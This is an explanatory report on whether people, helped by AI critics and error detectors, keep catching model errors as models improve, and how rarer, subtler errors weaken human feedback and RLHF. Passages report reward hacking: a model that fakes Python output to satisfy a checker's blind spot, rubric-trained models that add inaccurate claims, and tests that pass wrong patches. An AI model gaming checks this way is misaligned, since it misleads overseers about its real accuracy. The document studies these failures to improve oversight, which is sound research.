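At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools eventually reviewed more changes than people did. Such tools might make up for subtler errors, because developers can build them from the same models that write the output. The *assisted detection rate*, which is the detection rate of a rater who has an AI tool's help, could hold steady even if people working alone find fewer errors.

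Suppose a person working alone catches a share h of the errors. A tool points out a share c of them, and the person accepts a valid warning with probability k. If the person and the tool miss errors independently of each other, the assisted rate is

1 − (1 − h)(1 − ck)

If people alone catch 60% of errors (h), the tool points out 50% (c), and people believe 80% of its warnings (k), the two together catch 76%. If a better model's errors lower h to 40%, the tool has to point out 75% of them, instead of 50%, to keep the assisted rate at 76%. The assisted rate can also fall because people stop believing the warnings (a lower k), look less carefully once they have a tool (a lower h), or miss the same errors as the tool.

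### Larger models wrote better critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of help at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, two years before CriticGPT. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary gave the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom, and a critique corrected it to a video game.

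The researchers asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the researchers' best model. Labellers found flaws in 54% of that model's summaries when working alone and 78% with its critiques. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, which took little extra time. By the formula above, the critiques helped them find about a quarter of the hidden flaws they would otherwise have missed, but they still missed more than half of all the hidden flaws.

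Most of the extra flaws were minor. The largest increase was in omissions from the summary, which is encouraging because readers often overlook them.

Saunders and colleagues used five models of different ability to write summaries and critique them, in different pairings. The same critic wrote fewer helpful critiques of a stronger model's flawed summaries than of a weaker one's, so flaws did become harder to find as the writer's capability increased, at least for a model. But stronger models were also better critics, and this effect was larger, so they wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than weaker models did of theirs.

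This result has several limitations. Labellers decided without help which summaries counted as flawed, and unassisted labellers had missed 73% of the hidden flaws, so the comparison probably leaves out many of the errors that people find hardest to see. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. The models had learned only by imitating human examples, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold after reinforcement learning. Labellers saw critiques only from the best model, so they compared c across models but not the assisted detection rate.

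### Flaws that a model detects but cannot explain

A critic can tell a person where an error is only if it can put the error into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well models recognised flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws. They had each model write two answers to the same question and kept one of them, in two different ways:

- They kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw.
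- They had the model criticise both answers, and kept the one with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by people or, for the artificial tasks, by a program.

If a model could explain every flaw it detected, choosing answers by its critiques should work at least as well as choosing them by its ratings. For summaries, the ratings led to better choices, and the gap was about as large for the strongest model as for the weakest. The ratings also worked better for logic puzzles, but the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension. The researchers found no general tendency for the gap to close as models improved.

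Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because a model recognises the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often drew criticism. It could then rate a summary as probably flawed without having found a flaw to explain.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a related gap in newer models. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. When shown each of its answers and asked whether it was correct, the model approved 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. A probe of the model's internal activity was better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which wrong answers the model would reject.

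The probe predicted the model's later verdict, not whether the answer was correct, so this result doesn't show that the internal activity would expose the errors the model approves. A second probe predicted whether the model would correct a wrong answer when it changed its mind. It scored 0.61, a little better than guessing (0.5) and far from perfect (1).

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that weren't its own. The reported figures imply that it accepted about 31% of plausible substitutes and 1% of unrelated ones. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it rated most plausible, so it is likely to judge them poorly.

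### People who question the model

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge a model's answers better when they can question it. Each of 192 online participants received four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. The model's first answer was right for three of the four, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. They made a guess, questioned an OpenAI chatbot from 2023, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's first answer.

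The researchers count 72 cases in which a participant chose the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. Each participant had one question that the model first got wrong, so participants caught 72 of 192 errors, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they did not accept about 18% of the model's right answers.

In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose wrong beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives people competently.

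When there are only two options, a judge who rejects a wrong answer automatically picks the right one. If the model is right with probability p, a judge with detection rate d and false-alarm rate a does better than someone who always accepts the model's answer only if

d / a > p / (1 − p)

To do better than always accepting the answers of a model that is 75% accurate, a judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The participants were about twice as likely. For a model that is 95% accurate, the ratio must exceed 19. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the participants would have been right about 80% of the time on that model's answers, 15 points less than if they had always accepted them.

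Always accepting the answers isn't oversight, though, because it catches no errors. Per 100 answers, the participants caught about nine errors and rejected about 14 correct answers. Rejecting more correct answers than wrong ones is bad for someone who only wants the right answer, but the rejections might still be useful to someone looking for cases to pass on to an expert.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 GPT-4 answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, compared with 75% for GPT-4. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

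Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI output and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The researchers did not assign these ten people at random, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it gives no sign that seeing the model's answers helped.

The freelancers also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong, and so did a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer from a good model usually contains many true claims, so a reader who checks a few of them may be convinced. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

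In the first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the other half when the model's first answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a reliable improvement.

Bowman and colleagues reported a more optimistic result in 2022. People who could talk to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that people simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

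Recchia and colleagues also cite two experiments that varied capability. In one, by Khan and colleagues, a model argued for an answer that was wrong half of the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate. In the other, by Engels and colleagues, judges evaluated debates between two models. The judges did no worse when the debaters were stronger, and stronger judges did better. An opponent who looks for flaws seems to help judges more than a single persuasive adviser does. But the questions did not get harder as the debaters improved, so the experiment leaves out task shift.

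### Detectors that do worse on newer models

Some tools, such as factual-error detectors, work without any conversation and score how well a summary agrees with its source. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine datasets of summaries that people had checked and sorted the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The newest models were BART, PEGASUS and T5, which predate ChatGPT.

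They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong summaries a detector rejects and the share of correct ones it accepts. A detector that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The table compares the oldest models with the newest for four detectors on two collections of news articles, CNN/DM and XSum.

| Detector | CNN/DM, oldest | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
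|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 74.3% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |

On CNN/DM, detectors scored about ten points lower on average on the newest models than on the oldest. Tang and colleagues explain that the older models made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves, which are easier to detect. This is the composition effect again, this time in software rather than human raters. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each age group of models wherever a detector needed one, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't explain the drop.

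QAFactEval was the best detector on the old CNN/DM summaries, but its score fell almost 19 points on the newest. A single average would have hidden this drop, because about 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries came from the oldest models. Results on XSum were mixed, with some detectors doing better on newer models. Detectors therefore don't always get worse as the models they check improve, but good performance on an old model is weak evidence that a detector will do well on a new one.

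Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tested detectors on summaries by ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best of 12 detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. Many of the researchers work at Vectara, which makes some of the detectors. The team chose articles whose summaries popular detectors often disagreed about, so some detectors had to be wrong in those cases. The result shows that hard cases remained, but not that detection had become worse than it was for the models Tang and colleagues studied.

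These cases were also hard for people. Most of the 11 annotators were experts in this kind of error, but when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose substantially after they discussed the cases. Even these gold labels may therefore have missed some errors.

Better tools later scored much higher on the same benchmark. *FaithBench* reports a balanced accuracy of 56% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which used a new prompting method and a slightly larger set of articles, reports 79.5% for GPT-4o, 84% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 61% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Most of GPT-4o's improvement probably came from the method, and the differences between the models suggest that a more capable judge helps too.

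Models have also done badly on errors that people can find. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts mark errors in 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 to build a benchmark, *ReaLMistake*. The tasks needed no more than high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus caught only a small share of the errors, all 12 models did much worse than people, and taking a majority vote among models didn't help. Yet CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The results may differ because the tasks differ, or because OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques while Kamoi and colleagues only prompted their models.

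Detectors can also be good at one kind of error and poor at another. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared families of detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none was best on every benchmark. For example, detectors that look for differences between repeated answers will miss an error that the model makes every time. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. Similarly, a company that switches to a new model should test its detector on that model's errors before relying on it.

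### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Using a newer model as the checker avoids the problem of an outdated tool, but the newer checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the given accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means the models share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The researchers' version uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

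In a simple case, κ translates directly into a detection rate. Take questions with two options and two models that each get a share ε of them wrong. One answers, and the other rejects any answer that it would not have given. Its detection rate is

(1 − ε)(1 − κ)

and its false-alarm rate is ε(1 − κ). As models improve, ε falls, which raises the detection rate, but a rising κ lowers it. Suppose ε falls from 40% to 10% while κ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The detection rate goes from 48% to 45%, so the checker has gained nothing on the errors that remain, although false alarms have dropped from 32% to 5%. If κ had stayed at 0.2, the detection rate would have risen to 72%.

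The values of κ in this example are invented, but Goel and colleagues found that κ does rise as models become more accurate, meaning that they make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not seem to explain it. Using a checker from a different company therefore offers less protection than it used to.

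They also had nine models judge written answers by 39 models without an answer key. The judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. If the small model's written answers were about as accurate, at least 30 of every 100 were wrong but accepted by the judge.

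These results are correlations and the mistakes came from multiple-choice tests, so the numbers may not carry over to a long report or a program. A checker can also run the code, search a database or use proof-checking software instead of relying on what it already knows, and these tools do not share the model's mistakes. The risk is greatest in work that can't be checked this way.

### Warnings that mislead the reviewer

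A tool can also lower accuracy by warning about errors that don't exist, a problem OpenAI acknowledged with CriticGPT. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of unassisted ones. But labellers with help made more criticisms overall, so they made about 0.39 invalid ones per summary, compared with about 0.23 without help. They edited only 15% of the model critiques they used. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer can be indistinguishable from a good critique of a bad one.

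False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. Suppose a tool flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If a model errs in 40% of its outputs, 91% of the flags will mark real errors. If it errs in 2%, only 25% will, so reviewers will see about three false flags for every real one. Reviewers who learn to dismiss flags will dismiss some real ones too, and k will fall even though the tool has not changed. To keep 91% of its flags correct, the tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.15%.

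### Detection with better models and better tools

None of these studies measured how many errors people catch with AI help across several generations of models, so they don't establish whether the assisted detection rate rises, holds or falls. Tang and colleagues show that an unchanged tool can get worse at finding errors as models improve, and Saunders and colleagues show that a tool that improves with the models can get better at it. In neither result did a person have to decide whether to believe the tool.

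The assisted rate is most likely to hold where a person can confirm a warning much more easily than find the error. In the theorem translations described earlier, AI models found mistakes that specialist reviewers had missed, and the researchers could judge each warning by comparing two short statements. Nobody knows how many mistakes both the models and the reviewers missed.

On the law and medicine questions that Recchia and colleagues used, participants often couldn't tell whether the model's explanation was right, even after 20 minutes of research. If better models give more convincing wrong explanations in such fields, people with AI assistance could catch a smaller share of errors even as the tools improve.

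A direct test would add human raters to the pairings that Saunders and colleagues used. Raters would judge answers from several generations of models, with and without critiques from several generations of critics. Pairing each model's answers with a critic of the same generation would show whether assistance keeps up, and pairing newer answers with an older critic would show how quickly a critic becomes outdated. The raters would also need to see some correct answers with false warnings, at the rate the critic normally produces them. Otherwise, they could score well by believing every critique.

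## How rarer and subtler errors change the value of human feedback

In the earlier example of an older and a newer model, raters reject 38 of the old model's 100 answers and 14 of the new one's. Of these rejected answers, 32 of the old model's (84%) are wrong, but only 5 of the new model's (36%), because raters also reject a tenth of all correct answers and the new model gives more of those. Training the new model on these ratings penalises nine correct answers for every five wrong ones. Of the new model's approved answers, 94% are correct, compared with 90% of all its answers.

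### How much a rating reveals

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here, it is the average amount by which a rater's verdict reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The formula is

I = H(verdict) − H(verdict | truth)

H(verdict) is the uncertainty about whether a rater will approve an answer. If raters reject a share p of answers, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H(verdict | truth) is the uncertainty that remains after learning whether the answer is right, and it comes from the raters' mistakes. For the old model, H(verdict) is 0.96 bits and H(verdict | truth) is 0.57, so a rating gives 0.39 bits of information about whether the answer is right. For the new model, they are 0.58 and 0.52, so a rating gives 0.06 bits. About six ratings of the new model would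 therefore give as much information as one rating of the old model.

The new model's errors are rarer and harder to see. The table shows these two changes separately. In every case, raters reject 10% of correct answers.

| Wrong answers | Detection rate | Bits per rating | Share of the uncertainty about correctness that a rating removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 0.39 | 40% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.16 | 35% |
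| 40% | 50% | 0.15 | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.06 | 13% |

Either change alone would cut the information by more than half. The fall in the error rate accounts for about 70% of the total loss if it comes first, but only about a quarter if the detection rate falls first.

The last column shows that rarer errors make a rating less informative mainly because there is less left to find out. When errors become subtler instead, there is as much to find out as before, but the rater fails to find it.

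RLHF usually asks raters to compare two answers, which makes the problem worse. A comparison provides information about correctness only if one answer is right and the other wrong. If the two answers err independently, 48 of 100 pairs from the old model meet this condition, but only 18 of 100 from the new one do. Suppose raters judge each answer as before and choose at random when they judge both right or both wrong. They will pick the right answer in 41 of the 48 pairs and in about 13 of the 18. In the new model's other 82 pairs, raters choose based on style, length or tone, and the reward model learns from those choices too.

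### Why missed errors are worse than random mistakes

Mutual information does not distinguish raters' random slips from their blind spots, but the two affect training differently. Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, don't favor any particular way of writing and mostly cancel out over many ratings. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, training makes that error more common.

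Researchers have measured the difference in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and its verdict serves as the reward. They can add mistakes to an accurate checker and know exactly what they have changed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. When the errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

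J = 1 − wrong-approval rate − false-alarm rate

which is 0.7 for the old model's raters and 0.4 for the new one's. Training generally still works while J is positive, only more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training pushes it away from correct answers. The raters in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment may have crossed that line. If about half of the answers were correct, the rise in wrong verdicts from 42.9% to 58.5% with the task-specific reward model took J from 0.14 to −0.17.

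Random errors in feedback can do little damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and sometimes inverted the test results for every attempt at a problem. Inverting them 20% of the time lowered performance on problems outside the training set by less than one point, and 30% lowered it by about two points, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. The researchers note that these experiments do not model a checker's persistent blind spots.

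*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested blind spots in a checker, using sums with decimals. In the test closest to a subtle error, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model stopped improving. In another test, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code and make up its output, and its accuracy ended near zero. Very few wrong answers contained the word at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate did not predict this failure.

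By contrast, when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format, and the errors only delayed training. A rater who is consistently too strict may therefore be better than one who is consistently fooled. The evidence is less clear when the errors are random. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that checkers that accept too much did more damage than checkers that reject too much, for the same amount of error, but it also describes an experiment in which random false rejections did more damage than random false approvals.

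A blind spot also does little harm if the model can't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) predicted before training which tasks' tests would reward wrong programs, and checked the predictions against three families of models. A developer could use such predictions to repair the worst tests first.

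All of these experiments used programs or models as checkers. People may be harder to exploit because they don't all share the same blind spot, but RLHF trains the model on scores from a reward model, which is itself trained on people's ratings. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), if ratings consistently favour certain wording, the reward model will probably give that wording a higher score.

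More ratings don't solve this, because a majority vote doesn't help when the typical rater is wrong, as with the blood-cell labels described earlier. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, a single rater picks the correct answer 40% of the time, the majority of 11 raters picks it 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 picks it 2% of the time. In practice, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to a smaller starting set barely improved its reward model.

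Software can sometimes correct for biased raters. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes reward models trained on questions where three of every four responses reflected a known cognitive bias. On one dataset, ordinary reward models gave the right answer about 2% of the time, compared with 68% for a method that adjusted how rational it assumed each response was. But when an error is subtle, there may be no unbiased response to learn from.

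Ratings alone can't show how many errors the raters missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no method relying only on the information available during training can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving correct answers. Adding audits of whether answers were truly correct raised accuracy again. A few reliable judgements can therefore be more useful than many ordinary ones, provided that somebody can make the reliable ones.

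### Who rates, for how long and at what price

Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe very different kinds of rating work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators compared pairs of answers to train a reward model. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, professional annotators compared three answers at a time and could look facts up. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged pairs of answers for *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of models that judge answers about videos. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the data supplier Surge AI recruited subject experts. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed legal work.

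| Project | Raters | Time per item | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Fewer than 20 trained annotators | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair |
| *Cheems* | 29 annotators with bachelor's degrees | About 12 minutes | Not given |
| *PlaylistEval* | Screened crowd workers | Median of 7 to 11 minutes | $8.23 an hour |
| Yang and colleagues | 51 lawyers | Median of 1.9 minutes to compare two outputs, 4.7 to score one | Valued at $125 or $1,000 an hour, partly unpaid |
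| *Multimodal RewardBench* | Subject experts | Not given | $250 an hour |

The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues in 2024 took a median of about fifty minutes. A ten-second comparison would not reveal the kind of bug they were looking for, but it can still work well for choosing the clearer of two replies.

Large AI companies buy much of this work from suppliers, whose pay figures come mostly from advertisements and interviews. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports average pay of $111 an hour at Mercor, which finds experts for AI companies, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. Mercor offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI labs want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه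 الوظائف من المستقبل؟* puts Mercor's average at about $105, with about $50 for some general tasks. It also reports that Surge AI has advertised $300 to $500 an hour for management consultants and investment bankers.

Advertised pay is a poor guide to what raters receive or how good they are. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, reports that on 4 December 2026 the best-paying platform for law, medicine and finance advertised 12.5 times as much to workers in the United States as the worst-paying one. Dagens PS mentions data labellers who reported earning as little as 3 euros an hour, while a company recruiting Swedish speakers promised at least 26.

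These rates make rare errors expensive to find. A fifty-minute review at $111 an hour costs about $93. At the detection rates in the earlier example, each error caught would cost about $290 with the old model and $1,850 with the new one.

Suppliers also have to make sure that raters do the work themselves. Mercor's contractors must install software that tracks their time. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the company has caught some of them using AI to critique AI. When a rater does this, the company pays for human judgement it doesn't get, and the feedback may carry the blind spots of the model the rater consulted.

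### Fewer and longer ratings by specialists

AI critics and training for checkable answers, described earlier, could both make ratings more accurate. A company can also hire more knowledgeable raters and give them more time. If specialists caught 80% of the new model's errors instead of 50%, each rating would provide 0.16 bits of information, 2.6 times as much as before. But at Mercor's average pay, specialists would cost 3.6 times as much as ordinary trainers even if they worked as fast, so each dollar would buy less information. If they caught 90% of errors and rejected only 2% of correct answers, each rating would provide 0.32 bits, about five times the original amount, and the higher pay would be worthwhile.

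The comparison understates the specialists' advantage because it values each bit equally. Ordinary raters consistently miss some kinds of error that a specialist can recognise, and adding more ordinary raters doesn't fix this.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, however. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated answers about mental health. Only roughly 9% of the variation in their ratings of how well an answer handled boundaries came from the answers and not from the raters (an intraclass correlation of 0.087). They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn much more about individual raters than about the answers.

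Specialists may also run out of errors they can correct. Al Bayan reports that a speech and language consultant who worked for Mercor said the model learned so quickly from her corrections that within weeks it depended less on her expertise. According to Dagens PS, the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Surge AI, designs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer one in half an hour. If such an answer contains a subtle error, even Grechuk may need far longer than half an hour to find it.

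### Rubrics written by experts

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging answers to one question. An expert writes it once, and a judge model can then apply it to thousands of answers during training. This moves human effort from checking each answer to deciding what a good answer needs. Rubrics should help most with omissions, which people tend to overlook, because a rubric lists what an answer should include.

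凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for each question. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project stopped without warning two days after she started. It is hard to build expertise in judging a particular kind of answer when projects can end this abruptly.

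Yang and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps lawyers judge legal documents. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write the documents at three quality levels by varying its instructions. From task to task, the same lawyers alternated between scoring each document against an expert's rubric and choosing the better document in each pair. The pairwise comparisons ranked the better document first 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, hardly better than chance, and took more than twice as long. Lawyers gave both documents the same score on about three quarters of the individual criteria, so those criteria did not separate good work from very good work.

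But the better documents were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 comparisons, they estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If this holds for the whole experiment, removing that share would leave the comparisons at about 56%, close to the rubrics. Length may be a fair sign of quality in legal work, as Yang and colleagues point out, though a model can also learn to write longer documents that are no better. The documents differed in general quality and not in planted errors, so the experiment can't show which method finds more mistakes.

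Training on rubric scores can also leave some errors unpenalized. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that strong judge models preferred a trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but the untrained model's when they judged overall quality without it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports one such case, in which the judge preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, while judges preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on whether an answer contained certain statements, so it guarded against omissions but left the model free to add mistakes. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, which satisfied the rubric but were less accurate.

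Adding up points can also hide one decisive failure. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on clinical rubrics wrote 2,165 characters of other text before telling the user to call emergency services. The extra advice earned enough points to make up for the delay. As training raised the rubric score, the answers became less appropriate by physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers propose grouping the rubric's criteria into a few broader dimensions instead of summing them all, which needs no new ratings.

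### Choosing which answers people rate

People can rate the answers most likely to be wrong instead of rating answers at random. If selection raised the share of wrong answers from 10% to 40%, a rating of the new model would carry 0.15 bits of information instead of 0.06, even if raters still caught only half of the errors. A higher error rate would also help raters stay alert.

One method is to have several models judge an answer and send people the cases where the models disagree. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers that automatic checkers disagreed about were wrong. McAleese and colleagues instead gave priority to answers whose CriticGPT critiques scored highly, and found more real problems and fewer invented ones. Both methods need extra computing, which costs little compared with fifty minutes of a contractor's time.

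*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper without finished experiments, gives a theoretical reason to choose carefully which questions people rate. If raters give a weak signal on a small group of hard questions, the number of randomly chosen questions needed to learn the right behaviour grows in inverse proportion to the group's share of all questions. When that share is 1%, only about one rating in a hundred is of a hard question. A tool that recognises the hard questions avoids wasting ratings on the rest, but it doesn't help if raters reliably prefer the wrong answer on the hard ones, as in the voting example.

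Disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all make. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judge models carried only about as much information as two independent votes, so nine approvals are much weaker evidence than they appear. A trainer who rates only disputed answers would never see the shared errors, which may well be the subtlest. Spending some of the budget on randomly chosen answers would give the trainer some chance of catching those errors, and would show how often the models agree on something false.

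### Rewards from tests and proofs

When a program can check the answer, trainers do not need human ratings and can use raters' time for other tasks. The program does not get tired or respond to a confident tone, but its errors are systematic, and a model can learn to exploit them during training.

Gupta and Joshi found that checkers make different kinds of errors depending on what they test. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, mostly written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Unit tests more often accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an attacker that could try repeatedly got a known-incorrect patch past the tests. Better tests cost money, and having models write them is not an easy solution, because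 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair such gaps were defective.

When no test exists, some developers use a model as the checker, which brings back many of the problems of human raters. In one case, model judges approved an answer that consisted only of a colon. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model checker without an answer key whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the answers became stronger. Many researchers expect the same trend in human raters.

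### Planted errors that measure the raters

A company can also use planted errors to estimate how many errors each of its raters misses. Many projects already use a simpler test, made up of questions with known answers. In *PlaylistEval*, a tenth of the items were questions with obvious answers, and the researchers discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested 90 people on questions about which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain, and found that a person's performance on them was related to the quality of their other ratings.

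Easy test questions identify careless people, but they can't show whether a careful person will notice a subtle bug. To test that, the planted errors have to be about as subtle as the model's own, and someone with expertise has to make them.

Measuring each rater's detection rate can also take weeks or months. A company needs around 100 planted errors to estimate a person's rate to within about ten percentage points. If a tenth of the items contain one, a *Cheems* annotator who finishes 40 items a day would need about five weeks. A code reviewer who spends fifty minutes on each program would need about 100 working days, and by then the company may be training a different model. Pooling similar reviewers would be faster but would hide differences between them.

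A company that knows its raters' detection rate d and false-alarm rate a can work out the model's true error rate from the share r of answers they reject:

e = (r − a) / (d − a)

For the new model this is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 10%, which is correct. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly suggests estimating a rater's bias from answers with known labels and applying the estimate to later feedback. The estimate works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Even then, the company would know that about 5 of the 86 approved answers are wrong but not which ones, so it could trust its ratings less but not correct them.

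### Letting raters abstain

Raters who can't judge an answer may approve it because nothing looks wrong. If they can abstain instead, some of these missed errors will not enter training as good examples. Suppose raters of the new model abstain on 20 of the 86 answers they would have approved, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones. Then 1 of the remaining 66 approved answers is wrong, or 1.5% instead of 5.8%. This improvement depends on raters recognising the limits of their knowledge, because abstaining on 20 answers at random would leave the error rate at 5.8% on average.

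There is little evidence that people use the option to abstain well. McAleese and colleagues' contractors could decline any item but declined only 4%, typically because the item wasn't in English or was broken, even though the researchers saw that some reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' survey could say they were unsure, but often accepted wrong answers anyway. Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their field, which may work better because a lawyer can recognise an unfamiliar field before reading the answer but has no such warning of a subtle error.

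Raters also have to be able to abstain without losing pay, because paying only for completed items gives them a reason to guess. But if they earn the same for skipping, they have a reason to skip tedious answers. Knowing the correct verdicts for a few of the skipped answers would help distinguish honest doubt from laziness.

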